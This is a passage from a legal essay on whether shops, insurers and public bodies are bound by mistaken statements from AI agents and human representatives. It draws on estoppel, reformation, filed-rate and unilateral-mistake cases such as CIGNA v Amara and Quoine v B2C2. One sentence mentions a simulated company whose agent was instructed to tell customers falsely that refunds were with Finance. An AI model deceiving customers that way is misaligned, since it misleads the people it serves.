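The fourth element, knowledge or intention, looks hard for the camera customer to prove, because nobody at the shop read the chat. But Brennan thought that courts could easily infer knowledge or intention from the making of a promise, and a shop that sets up an agent to answer questions about returns presumably intends customers to use the answers. The first element depends on the wording. "I'm sure we can sort something out after day 30" gives her only a hope, which is not enough.

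Australian law has still not fully settled whether promissory estoppel is a cause of action at all. Silink's *Can Promissory Estoppel be an Independent Source of Rights* quotes a later judge who found "some uncertainty" on the point.

### What the customer would receive

Courts that allow the claim still have to choose a remedy. Brennan thought the purpose was to prevent harm from reliance, so a court should enforce the promise only as far as that requires, which is the minimum needed to avoid injustice.

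In version B, the customer gets £150 on both the expectation measure and the reliance measure. Anything less would leave her worse off for having asked, so the minimum is £150 too. But the shop may have a cheaper way to provide it. If the shop could resell the camera for £320, taking it back for £400 would cost only £80 and leave her just as well off.

Now suppose she first asks on day 35, when the 30 days have passed, and the agent tells her she has 60. A friend has just offered her £280 for the camera, but she turns him down because she expects a full refund. On day 45 the shop refuses to take the camera back. By then the friend has bought another one and hers would sell for £250, so she has lost £30 by believing the agent.

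| When she asks, and what she would otherwise have done | Expectation | Reliance | Minimum to avoid injustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20: returned it for £400 | £150 | £150 | £150, or a return for £400 |
| Day 20: kept it anyway | No estoppel | No estoppel | No estoppel |
| Day 35: sold it to the friend for £280 | £150 | £30 | £30 |

Under Brennan's approach, she should get £30 in the day-35 case. An American court could award either sum under section 90, but the radio illustration supports £30. In England, promissory estoppel would probably give her nothing, because her right to return the camera had ended before the agent spoke. Estoppel by representation could give her the full £150, because it treats the agent's statement as true.

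Judges in much larger cases have disagreed about which measure to use. In *Commonwealth v Verwayen* (1990), the Australian government told an injured sailor it would not argue that he had sued too late, then argued it anyway. A narrow majority held the government to its word. Brennan dissented because he thought paying the sailor's wasted legal costs would undo the harm. In *Giumelli v Giumelli* (1999), the High Court of Australia recorded how the judges in *Verwayen* had disagreed about the basis of equitable estoppel.

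English judges often start from the promise in proprietary estoppel, a related doctrine that covers promises of an interest in property and can support a claim. The UK Supreme Court's *Guest and another (Appellant) v Guest (Respondent)* (2022) concerned a couple's promises to their eldest son about the family farm. *Proprietary Estoppel in the Supreme Court* explains that Lord Briggs, for the majority, treated fulfilling the promise as the starting point in many cases, subject to reductions for practicality and fairness. He rejected valuing both the promise and the harm and awarding the lower amount. The minority preferred the method that produced the smaller award, according to Serle Court's *Guest v Guest*. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports that the parents could choose between putting the farm in trust for their children and paying their son at once, with a reduction because he would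 receive the money early. A court could give the shop a similar choice between £150 and taking the camera back.

### CIGNA v. Amara

The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) is the closest match to a conflict between an agent's statement and official terms, although it involved no AI. An employer had described its pension plan to about 25,000 people in summaries that contradicted the plan.

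Until 1998, CIGNA paid its retired employees an annuity based on salary and years of service. It then switched most employees to individual accounts that grew with yearly contributions and interest. It told them that the new plan would "significantly enhance" its retirement program, that the opening deposit was worth as much as all the benefits they had already earned, and that the company would save no money. But the change saved CIGNA $10 million a year, although the company later said it had spent the savings on other benefits. Janice Amara had earned the right to retire at 55 on $1,833 a month, but her opening deposit would have bought her $900 a month at that age.

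The written plan promised each employee the greater of the old annuity earned by the end of 1997 or the balance of the new account. Some people could therefore work for years before their pension rose. The trial judge rewrote the guarantee so that employees would receive the old annuity plus whatever they earned under the new plan from 1998, without the opening deposit. In the Supreme Court's example, the rewritten plan would give a 32-year-old both the annuity of $11,667 a year he had already earned and his later contributions, instead of only the greater amount.

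The judge had relied on a part of ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, that lets employees recover benefits due under "the terms of the plan". The U.S. Supreme Court held that this provision did not authorise him to change the terms, and that the summaries were not themselves terms. It gave three reasons:

- The statute requires summaries to inform employees of their rights "under the plan", which suggests that the summaries are something separate.
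- The statute gives the power to write the plan to its sponsor and the job of explaining it to its administrator, even if one company does both.
- If every summary were binding, administrators would write summaries like lawyers.

The third reason applies well to AI agents. If every answer about returns became a contract term, firms would have their agents recite the full terms, and customers would learn less from asking.

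After that holding, Justice Breyer's majority opinion discussed another provision of ERISA, which allows "appropriate equitable relief", and pointed to three remedies that resembled what the judge had ordered. Reformation would rewrite the plan. Estoppel would hold CIGNA to what it had told employees, but they would have to show that they had relied on it and been harmed as a result. Surcharge would make CIGNA pay for the harm caused by breaching its trustee-like duties in managing the plan. Employees seeking surcharge would have to prove that the breach had harmed them, but not that they had relied on the summaries. Someone who never read the summaries might still have been harmed, for example because colleagues would have warned them if the summaries had been accurate.

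Breyer left the lower courts to decide whether any of these remedies suited the case. Justice Scalia agreed with the holding but called the discussion of remedies "purely dicta", and so not binding. He also doubted that reformation was available, because CIGNA had written the plan as its sponsor but the summaries as its administrator, which legally made the misstatements those of a third party. He accepted that the result might differ if the third party had been the contracting party's agent. A shop's chatbot doesn't raise this problem, since it speaks for the company that made the sale.

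On remand, the trial court ordered the same benefits, this time through reformation. It did not examine estoppel. It found that surcharge was also available but did not order it, partly because surcharge was harder to fit into a class action. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Amara v. CIGNA Corp* (2014), 13 years after the employees had sued. It relied on evidence that CIGNA had misled them on purpose. CIGNA had told its benefits staff not to give employees comparisons of the old and new plans, and in an internal memo it noted with satisfaction that it had avoided any significant negative reaction. In a CIGNA survey, 92% of those who replied had read the material thoroughly, yet the company could not produce one employee who had understood the drawbacks.

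The Second Circuit stressed that this was "not a case of mere mistake or error in describing a plan", and a firm whose chatbot makes an honest mistake can cite that sentence in its defense. Surcharge would also do little for the camera customer, because a shop is not her trustee. It could matter a great deal to an employee whose pension administrator answers questions through an AI agent.

### Changing the text itself

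Unlike estoppel, reformation (called rectification in English law) corrects the document itself. If a court reformed the camera sale contract, the returns clause would give the customer 60 days, and she would not have to prove that she had relied on the agent.

But the test for reformation is much stricter. Under the rules the Second Circuit applied, either both sides must have made the same mistake, so that the document fails to record what they meant, or one side must have been mistaken while the other committed fraud or acted inequitably. The evidence must be clear and convincing.

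An answer that an AI agent makes up will rarely meet either test. In version A, the customer thought she was buying on 60-day terms, but the shop's managers meant to sell on 30-day terms, so they did not share her mistake. The agent's output is weak evidence of what the managers intended. A court would look at how they had set up the agent, as the official comment on electronic contracts suggests. Sometimes that setup will help the customer. Suppose the managers had approved a 60-day promotion and put it in the agent's prompt, but forgotten to update the returns clause. The shop and the customer would both have meant 60 days, and a court could correct the clause.

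An error that nobody noticed is not fraud either. But people can commit fraud through an agent by instructing it to mislead customers, as the simulated company did when it made its agent say that refund requests were with Finance. A shop might also learn from its transcripts that the agent was promising 60 days, see that sales had risen, and leave the agent running while enforcing 30 days. That would look much more like CIGNA's conduct, and the customers' mistake would then be enough for a court to reform the contract.

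In version B, reformation fails whatever the shop knew. As Scalia pointed out, reformation gives effect to what the parties intended when they made the contract, and a later misstatement does not change that intent.

The Second Circuit has since allowed reformation of a pension plan without fraud or mistake, according to Littler's *Second Circuit Rules ERISA Plan Can Be Reformed Absent Any Mistakes, Fraud*. But the plan's terms in that case violated ERISA. An ordinary 30-day returns period is lawful, so the ruling would not help the camera customer.

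### Whether estoppel rewards carelessness

A firm might object that these rules reward people who do not read. The customer had accepted terms that gave her 30 days, and she could have looked them up. Some judges have sympathised with this view. In an English case, Justice Robert Goff reasoned that people can generally be expected to know that a free promise does not bind without a contract. The Hong Kong government once spent a substantial sum on a developer's property under an agreement marked "subject to contract". The developer withdrew, and the Privy Council rejected the government's estoppel argument because both sides had kept the right to withdraw.

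The usual answer is that reliance must be reasonable. Under the official comment on section 90, a court can consider how definite and substantial the reliance was compared with the remedy sought, how formal the promise was, and the commercial setting. The camera customer does well on most of these. She checked by asking a direct question through a channel the shop provided, received a definite answer and acted on it, with only £400 at stake. A wholesaler who delayed returning 500 cameras because of one chat message would have a weaker case, since that much money justifies an email to a manager.

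*Waltons* is harder to defend on this ground. The Mahers' solicitor knew that Waltons had not signed and never followed up on the missing document. The Mahers won because Waltons knew they were building and said nothing. By the same reasoning, a firm that reads its agent's transcripts and doesn't correct its customers is in a poor position to complain that they were careless.

The strength of the objection also depends on how much the court awards. In version B, an award of £150 puts the customer where she would have been if she had read the terms and returned the camera in time, so she gains nothing by not reading them. If she asks on day 35, the expectation measure leaves her £120 better off than a careful customer, who would have known that the deadline had passed and sold the camera to the friend for £280. In that case the objection is a good reason to award only the £30 she lost.

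## Where the official text wins even if the customer was misled

Some businesses and most public bodies are in a much stronger position than the camera shop. Even if their representative answers a direct question wrongly, and the customer sensibly relies on the answer and loses money, a court may still apply the official text. Courts have given several reasons for this, few of which apply to an ordinary shop.

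### Prices filed with a regulator

In 1910 G. A. Maxwell bought two return tickets from Nashville to Salt Lake City. He had been asking the railroad since January about going out by one route and back by another. The ticket agent set the route and quoted a fare of $49.50 each, but the published fare for that route was $78.65. The railroad sued Maxwell for the $58.30 difference.

The Tennessee courts ruled for Maxwell, who they found was "in no way at fault". The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad Company v. Maxwell* (1915). Federal law required railroads to file their fares with a regulator and made the filed fare the only lawful charge. Passengers had to pay it even if they did not know it or an agent had misquoted it. Maxwell could have travelled by several other routes at the price he paid, but that did not help him because he had asked for this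 one. He could win only by showing that the tariff allowed the lower fare.

This is the filed-rate doctrine. The Court conceded that it could cause hardship, but said that Congress had adopted the policy to prevent unjust discrimination between customers. If misquoted fares were binding, a railroad could deliberately misquote fares to favoured shippers, and a secret discount would look just like a clerk's mistake, so the doctrine applies whatever the carrier's motive.

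It also covers promises about service. In the US Supreme Court's *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Central Office Telephone, Inc* (1998), a small company bought long-distance capacity from AT&T in bulk and resold it. An AT&T sales representative had predicted that new locations would be connected within 30 days of an order. The reseller also understood from her and AT&T's brochures that AT&T would divide the bills correctly among the reseller's customers. In its tariff, AT&T promised only reasonable efforts to meet dates and stated that it would not allocate charges. The connections came late, and the bills showed the reseller's customers the whole bulk discount instead of the half the reseller meant to pass on.

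A jury awarded the reseller $13 million in lost profits, which the trial judge cut to $1.154 million. The Supreme Court held that the reseller could recover nothing on these claims, because faster service at the same price is effectively a discount. The Court had refused for the same reason in an earlier case to enforce a railroad's promise to carry racehorses on a fast train. The reseller pointed out that AT&T gave other customers the same extras free, but the Court replied that this would only tend to show that AT&T was breaking the law with them too.

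The reseller had also sued in tort, and that claim failed because it concerned the same missing services. Rehnquist (1998), concurring, stressed that the tort claim was barred only for that reason. A customer may therefore still have a case if the claim doesn't amount to a demand for better terms than the tariff provides.

The doctrine makes sense only where the law requires one price for everyone. The United States has since abolished tariff filing for domestic air fares and most long-distance calls, but many electricity and gas suppliers still file their rates. If such a supplier's AI agent quotes a household less than the filed rate, the household will probably still have to pay the filed rate.

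### Canadian airline tariffs

Canadian airlines must publish a tariff for domestic flights and may not apply a fare or condition that is not in the tariff. As written, this resembles the rule in *Maxwell*. An airline could argue that a bereavement refund outside its tariff is a condition it may not apply. Air Canada raised this defence in *Moffatt* but did not prove it.

But the reason for the American rule is much weaker in Canada. Canadian airlines set their own domestic fares and change them constantly, so two passengers in the same row may have paid very different prices. The duty to publish a tariff mainly protects passengers from charges and conditions that the airline has not disclosed. If an airline ignores its tariff, the Canadian Transportation Agency can order it to apply the tariff and compensate passengers for their expenses. It would be odd to use that protection against a passenger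 the airline had misinformed.

The tribunal also awarded Moffatt damages for a false statement rather than changing the fare. An American court applying the filed-rate doctrine would probably see little difference between the two, since the award equalled the discount. A Canadian court could more easily separate them, because compensating a customer for a careless answer doesn't defeat any policy of equal fares.

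### Public money in the United States

In March 1945 a family of Idaho farmers applied to a government corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they had reseeded 400 of those acres after a winter crop, and the agents replied that the whole crop was insurable. But the previous month the corporation had published a regulation in the Federal Register that excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the corporation refused to pay.

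In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government insurer could refuse to pay. The majority accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the insurer's agents, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative is exceeding their authority, even if the representative doesn't know it. A published regulation set the limits of the agents' authority, and publication counted as notice to everyone, so the farmers could not rely on the agents' apparent authority.

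Justice Jackson, dissenting, called it "an absurdity" to suppose that every farmer knows what is in the Federal Register. A farmer who read it all would "never get time to plant any crops." The majority had quoted a saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why the corners should be "a one-way street." His argument about notice is better than the majority's. The majority's stronger point was that, whatever farmers have read, courts must respect the conditions Congress sets for spending public money.

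In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court turned that point into a constitutional rule. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office told him that he would lose it only if he earned too much in two consecutive years, and gave him an official form with the same rule. The form had been correct in 1981, but Congress had since reduced the period to one year. Richmond worked overtime in 1986, earned $19,936, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993.

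The outdated form did not entitle Richmond to the payment, even though an outdated promotion in a chatbot's prompt can bind a shop. His money would have come from the Treasury, and the Constitution allows such payments only where a statute provides for them, which the statute here did not. The Court feared that if wrong advice could bind the government, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could get around it by telling people that it did not apply.

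The Court also predicted that a government bound by its employees' advice would give less of it, which would most hurt people who can't afford private advisers. *CIGNA v. Amara* contains a similar argument about plan summaries. The prediction is plausible, but the Court's rule leaves those same people with the loss when the free advice is wrong.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the constitutional argument was a "red herring", because Congress had already set aside money for the pensions and the dispute was about the rules for paying it out. He asked whether the majority would really take away a disabled serviceman's whole pension because the serviceman had believed a promise that re-enlisting would not affect it. The majority left open whether estoppel could ever work against the government in a case that did not involve Treasury money.

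It also pointed out that Congress can compensate people itself. Under a 1989 law, someone who fails to apply for certain Social Security benefits because an official misinformed them can be treated as having applied on the date of the misinformation, if they were otherwise eligible by then. This fixes the missed deadline without giving anyone a benefit they never qualified for.

### Assurances by English public bodies

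English courts are more willing to hold a public body to what it said. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body that gives someone a clear assurance may have to honour it, even without a contract.

The assurance must be very clear. In 1990, MFK Underwriting and other investors lost a case over the tax on gains from certain bonds. Tax officials had answered questions about how they would tax those gains, and the Inland Revenue later took a less favourable view. Lord Justice Bingham said that, to hold the Revenue to an answer, taxpayers must disclose everything relevant and make it plain that they want a considered ruling on which they mean to rely, and the answer must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Someone who types a quick question into a tax authority's chatbot would struggle to meet the first two conditions, even if the answer sounded confident.

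The health authority gave Miss Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in an accident in 1971, a clear assurance. According to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House and assured them that it would be their "home for life". It later decided to close Mardon House as well, but the Court of Appeal upheld an order cancelling that decision. The Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Notes on key cases* summarises the test as whether breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. The authority had not shown that any public interest outweighed its promise.

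Coughlan got to stay in her home, and the court did not have to award her any money. The authority had made the promise to only a few people, and it had the legal power to keep it. English courts generally won't use a legitimate expectation to make a public body do what a statute forbids. Richmond would therefore probably have lost in England too, since Congress had removed the two-year rule. English and American courts differ most when an official promises something that the public body is free to grant. An English court will then consider how unfair it would be to break the promise, while an American court is likely to ask first whether the official had the authority to make it.

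### The letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) differs because the tax office had the power to do what its letter described. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After talking to Pintarich, an officer named Celantano typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter thanked Pintarich for promising to pay his account and agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest.

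Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then decided that he still owed most of the interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He testified that he had made no decision about the interest, because he believed, wrongly, that only a more senior officer had the authority to cancel so much.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only an outward expression. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often".

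Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that government departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt. Celantano had been doing his job, had the necessary authority and had meant to send a letter. If he had dictated it and signed a mistyped version without checking it, nobody would deny that the office had made a decision. Kerr thought officials should not be able to disown what looks like a decision by describing what they were thinking. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

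Kerr's view is more convincing, especially now that an AI agent can write thousands of such letters without an official thinking about any of them. Under the majority's test, none of those letters would record a decision unless a statute gave the system's output that status. An agency could then rely on the letters that suited it and disown the others. The majority said that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter failed to reflect its conclusion, but an agency that leaves the work to software could easily show that no official had reached a conclusion.

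The ruling was narrow. The court never ruled on contract or estoppel, because by the time the judges asked at the hearing whether Pintarich wanted to argue either, it was too late to add those grounds. Kerr thought they were "not without potential merit". The mental-process test also doesn't apply to a dispute with a shop, since the outcome under contract law generally depends on what a reasonable customer would have understood from the shop's words.

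Australian legislation can address the problem directly. Under drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), a system may make an administrative decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly authorises it. A 2026 bill on the national disability scheme would allow computers to process claims and payments, among other tasks. An amendment described in the Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) would require the scheme's agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Publication could let people find out that a computer was making decisions, but it would not by itself settle what happens when the computer misinforms them.

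### Who pays when automated guidance is wrong

Public bodies also use software to explain the law. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) surveyed such tools across the US federal government and interviewed the officials who ran them. The immigration service's virtual assistant, Emma, had answered more than 35 million questions. Blank and Osofsky found that the tools sometimes presented unsettled law as clear and left out exceptions. Officials said that the information was correct, and also that people did not or could not rely on it.

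*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) discusses an example from Blank and Osofsky in which a recent graduate asks the tax authority's online assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. If the answer is too generous and the graduate enrols because of it, the graduate still owes the tax. If an answer is too strict, the user may pay more than the law requires and never find out. Automated answers save the agency money, but users pay for errors in either direction. People with tax advisers can check the answers against the law, so the cost falls mainly on people without one.

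Blank and Osofsky recommend dividing the risk according to whether the tool's statement depends on what the user entered. If it doesn't, users should be able to hold the agency to it when their reliance is reasonable. If it does, they should at least be able to use it as a defence against penalties. The distinction is sensible because an agency can check a general statement before publishing it but can't check whether a user has described their finances correctly. "You have 60 days to return it" is normally a general statement, so the shop would bear the risk under this approach.

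Because of *Richmond*, only Congress could adopt the first recommendation for payments that a statute forbids. Relief from penalties is easier to justify, since the person still pays the tax that everyone else pays. Blank and Osofsky would also let users download a record of the conversation, which would have helped many of the people in these cases.

### Insurance cover

Private insurers in the United States have a similar but weaker protection. In most states, waiver and estoppel can stop an insurer from relying on a policy condition but cannot extend the policy to a risk it never covered. Suppose a travel insurer's AI agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to report an accident when the policy gives her 30. If she reports it on day 45, the insurer may be unable to enforce the deadline. If the agent tells her that the policy covers skiing when the policy excludes it, she has no cover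 for skiing under the usual rule.

The usual justification is that an insurer should not have to pay for a risk for which it received no premium. All policyholders fund claims through premiums based on the written exclusions. That argument is reasonable but not overwhelming, because an insurer chooses its agents and can include the cost of their mistakes in its premiums, as it does other business costs.

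The exceptions mostly concern cases in which the insurer caused the gap in cover or made it worse:

- An insurer that defends a customer in a lawsuit without reserving the right to deny cover may have to pay, if the customer lost the chance to run their own defence.
- In *Harr v. Allstate* (1969), New Jersey's highest court held that an insurer can be bound if it or its agent misdescribes the cover before or at the time of sale, even innocently, and the customer reasonably relies on that.
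- In *Crown Life v. McBride* (1987), Florida's highest court allowed a promise to create cover where refusing to enforce it would sanction fraud or another injustice.

The New Jersey exception matters most for AI agents, because a customer who hears the truth before buying can look for another policy. A false answer given only after the accident usually doesn't take away that chance. The customer may also have a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require a court to rewrite the policy.

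### Whether a shop can use these reasons

There is a good case for following the official text when the money would come from a fund shared with other people, when the law is meant to treat all customers alike, or when the speaker promises something the organisation has no legal power to do. An ordinary returns policy meets none of these conditions.

In a mutual warranty scheme, members pay into a shared fund and can claim only for listed faults, so honouring a mistaken promise to one member would use up money set aside for the others. By contrast, if the shop loses the dispute over the camera, it pays £150 out of its own revenue. Its other customers might eventually pay slightly more, but they have not contributed to a fund reserved for 30-day returns. The shop can also reduce the cost by correcting its agent.

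A shop is also generally free to treat customers differently. It can send a voucher to just one customer, or give loyalty members 90 days to return goods and everyone else 30, as long as it doesn't break discrimination law. A railroad in 1910 could not lawfully have offered Maxwell a private discount, so the mistaken fare threatened the system of equal prices. Giving the camera customer 60 days threatens no such system. A shop that advertises the same terms for everyone has a slightly better argument, but if the shop broke that commitment, it would be odd to make the customer who believed its agent bear the loss.

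No law prevents the shop from taking back a working camera on day 45 either, and a manager could agree to it. The shop itself chose the 30-day limit and any term that stops the chatbot from changing it. By contrast, the exclusion of reseeded wheat was a regulation made under an Act of Congress, and neither the local agents nor the farmers could waive it.

The argument that liability leads to less advice applies to shops too. After a few expensive mistakes, a retailer might have its agent answer every question with a link to the terms. But helpful answers bring in sales, so a retailer, unlike a benefits office, has that reason to keep giving them. It can also pay for occasional wrong answers out of what the others earn.

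Retailers sometimes face legal limits of their own. If a Scottish shop's AI agent offers whisky below Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, the shop cannot lawfully sell it at that price, even if the customer reasonably believed the offer. A court would probably refuse to enforce the offer, but a customer who had driven across town for the whisky might still claim the cost of the journey.

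## Statements the customer had reason to doubt

An ordinary firm lacks most of a public body's defences, but it doesn't have to honour every absurd statement its agent makes. A customer who knows that an offer is a mistake cannot accept it and hold the firm to it. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, because only one side is mistaken. Legal systems differ on whether the customer must have known of the mistake or only had good reason to know, and the rule is hard to apply when software made the contract.

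### Obvious mistakes about price

In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of 30,000 Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. About three skins weighed a pound, so the quote was roughly a third of what they intended. The trade priced skins by the piece, and the two sides had negotiated on that basis. The buyer sued when the sellers refused to deliver, but he lost because he could not reasonably have thought they meant the quoted price.

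The best-known case about an online shop comes from Singapore. *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* (2005) describes how an employee of Digilandmall accidentally uploaded a training template to its website, changing the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. Before the company noticed, 784 people had ordered more than 4,000 printers. Six friends had ordered 1,606 of them, for about S$106,000 instead of S$6.2 million. According to the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), they placed their orders in the early hours of the morning, after searching the web for the printer's real price. The shop's system sent them confirmations within minutes. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the shop won on the defence of unilateral mistake, though its other defences failed.

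Singapore has two versions of the rule. Under the common law version, the contract is void if the buyer actually knew that the seller had made a mistake about a term, such as the price. A court can infer this knowledge from the circumstances, and it treats a buyer who shut his eyes to the obvious as having known. The equitable version applies if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the seller shows that the buyer acted unconscionably. The seller's carelessness doesn't rule out relief, though the court can take it into account. English law probably has only the common law version.

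American law is easier on the mistaken party. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, that party can escape a seriously unfavourable contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party bore the risk of it. Under section 154, a party bears that risk if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A customer could argue that a firm bears the risk when it lets an AI agent quote prices while knowing that such agents make things up.

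In the camera dispute, the shop would struggle to show that the customer had reason to doubt the agent, because 60 days is a normal returns period. Even if she had read the 30-day clause that morning, she might have assumed the agent was describing a promotion.

The common law rule applies only to mistakes about the terms of the deal. In *Statoil*, an English case, a company settled a claim over shipping delays after its employee used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date was only a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms. If a shop's AI agent leaves a zero off the price of a £400 camera, the mistake is about a term. If the agent cuts the price to £200 because its stock data wrongly lists the camera as discontinued, the sale probably binds the shop, since the mistake concerns only the reason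 for the price.

### Quoine v B2C2

Two programs can trade with each other before anyone sees the price. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on mistakes in contracts made this way.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, and the exchange ran short of offers. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency Ethereum might be unable to repay it, and automatically closed their positions by buying Ethereum for them at the best price available.

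The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its software and programmed it to use a price of 10 Bitcoin per unit of Ethereum whenever there were too few other orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 made 13 trades at about 250 times that rate and received 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

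Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. A risk statement elsewhere on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine had not given users enough notice of that statement to make it part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of the two customers' mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected the argument. They held that the customers were not mistaken about a term, because both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers had only assumed, wrongly, that the exchange would not break down.

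The majority also held that B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades at the time, so the judges looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They counted anything he learned up to the time of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it gets no protection. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not thought in detail about who might accept it. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority gave it no weight because the contracts already existed.

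Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the email settled the matter. The majority's test could help Quoine only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or had known that every trade at his price would be a mistake. The test left out the state of the market that night, which is normally the best evidence of whether a price is a mistake. Mance would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, where a court can refuse relief if the currency has passed to an innocent buyer.

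The majority anticipated this objection and answered that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results. That answer is reasonable for professional traders, who can write such a right into their exchange's rules, but it is less persuasive for a customer and a shop that have never discussed the possibility.

### Output that nobody foresaw

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". A language model can give different answers to the same question, and no programmer chooses its sentences, so a court may have nobody whose foresight it could usefully examine.

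This problem doesn't arise in most chatbot disputes. In *Quoine* the side that wanted to keep the bargain had acted through software, but the camera customer read the agent's answer herself, so a court can ask directly what she knew, as it did with the six friends and their printers.

It is harder to say whether the shop made a mistake, since none of its staff thought about this conversation. A customer could borrow the *Quoine* majority's first argument and say that the shop only made a wrong assumption about how well its agent would work. Taken that far, the argument would make a dealer sell a car for a dollar if its chatbot offered one. But both programs in *Quoine* did what their designers wanted, unlike such a chatbot. Digilandmall is the closer comparison, because its website also displayed a price that nobody at the company had chosen.

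The programmer test is hard to apply when the customer has an AI agent too. Her agent might find a £4,000 camera mispriced at £40 and buy ten overnight. The company that trained the model knew nothing about cameras or this shop. Under the majority's approach, the knowledge of the person running the program also counts, so the customer would lose if she had told the agent to look for pricing errors or had seen the price and let it continue. If she had only asked for a good deal and gone to bed, she might keep the cameras. Under Mance's approach, the shop could cancel the sale because she would recognise the error when she woke up.

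Mance's test suits AI agents better because a court can apply it without finding anyone who predicted the output. Its drawback is that a sale can be undone after it is made. This matters more on an exchange than in a shop that has not yet posted the cameras. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades.

### Article 8 of the Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what it produces. Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception for surprises. The other party to the contract cannot rely on the system's action if both of these conditions hold:

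1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

For the first condition, a court considers what the firm could reasonably have expected at the time, not what it actually expected. The court takes into account the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and any information the firm had about the system. The second condition covers both actual knowledge and what a reasonable person would have known. Article 8 gives firms more protection than the equitable rule in Singapore because it does not require unconscionable conduct.

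| Agent's statement | Could the firm have expected it? | Should the customer have known? | Can she rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days to return a camera | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% off a large order, after an hour of persuasion | Probably not, if the agent had no power to give discounts | Yes | Probably not |
| A new car for $1 | No | Yes | No |

Whether a customer has reason to doubt an 80% discount depends on the setting. In a clearance sale, 80% off last year's stock is normal. A shop that lets its agent issue discount codes of any size can also expect it to issue a large one eventually.

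The first condition may be difficult for well-informed firms to meet. Everyone who deploys a language model knows that it sometimes produces nonsense, so a customer could argue that no particular piece of nonsense is unexpected. According to UNCITRAL's official guide, however, the drafters discussed unexpected actions as ones that would have led the party to refuse the contract, or to insist on fundamentally different terms, had it known about them from the outset. On that reading, the sale of a car for a dollar is unexpected however much the dealer knew about chatbots. The 60-day return period is not, because a shop that already gives customers 30 days to return a camera would be unlikely to refuse a £400 sale over another 30.

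Article 8 can remove a single term and leave the rest of the contract in place. If an agent sold the camera for £400 with a promise to take it back at any time in the next 20 years, the shop could disown the promise without cancelling the sale. The shop and a customer can also agree that article 8 will not apply. The article doesn't affect other rules on mistake, so a firm that fails to meet its conditions may still be able to use those rules.

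The drafters were not sure the article was needed. Some thought existing law could deal with surprises, and that a special rule for automated contracts might interfere with it. Their doubt is understandable for the easy cases in the table, which would have the same result under *Hartog*. Article 8 would make more difference in England when a customer should have known about a mistake but did not.

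### When the customer makes the mistake

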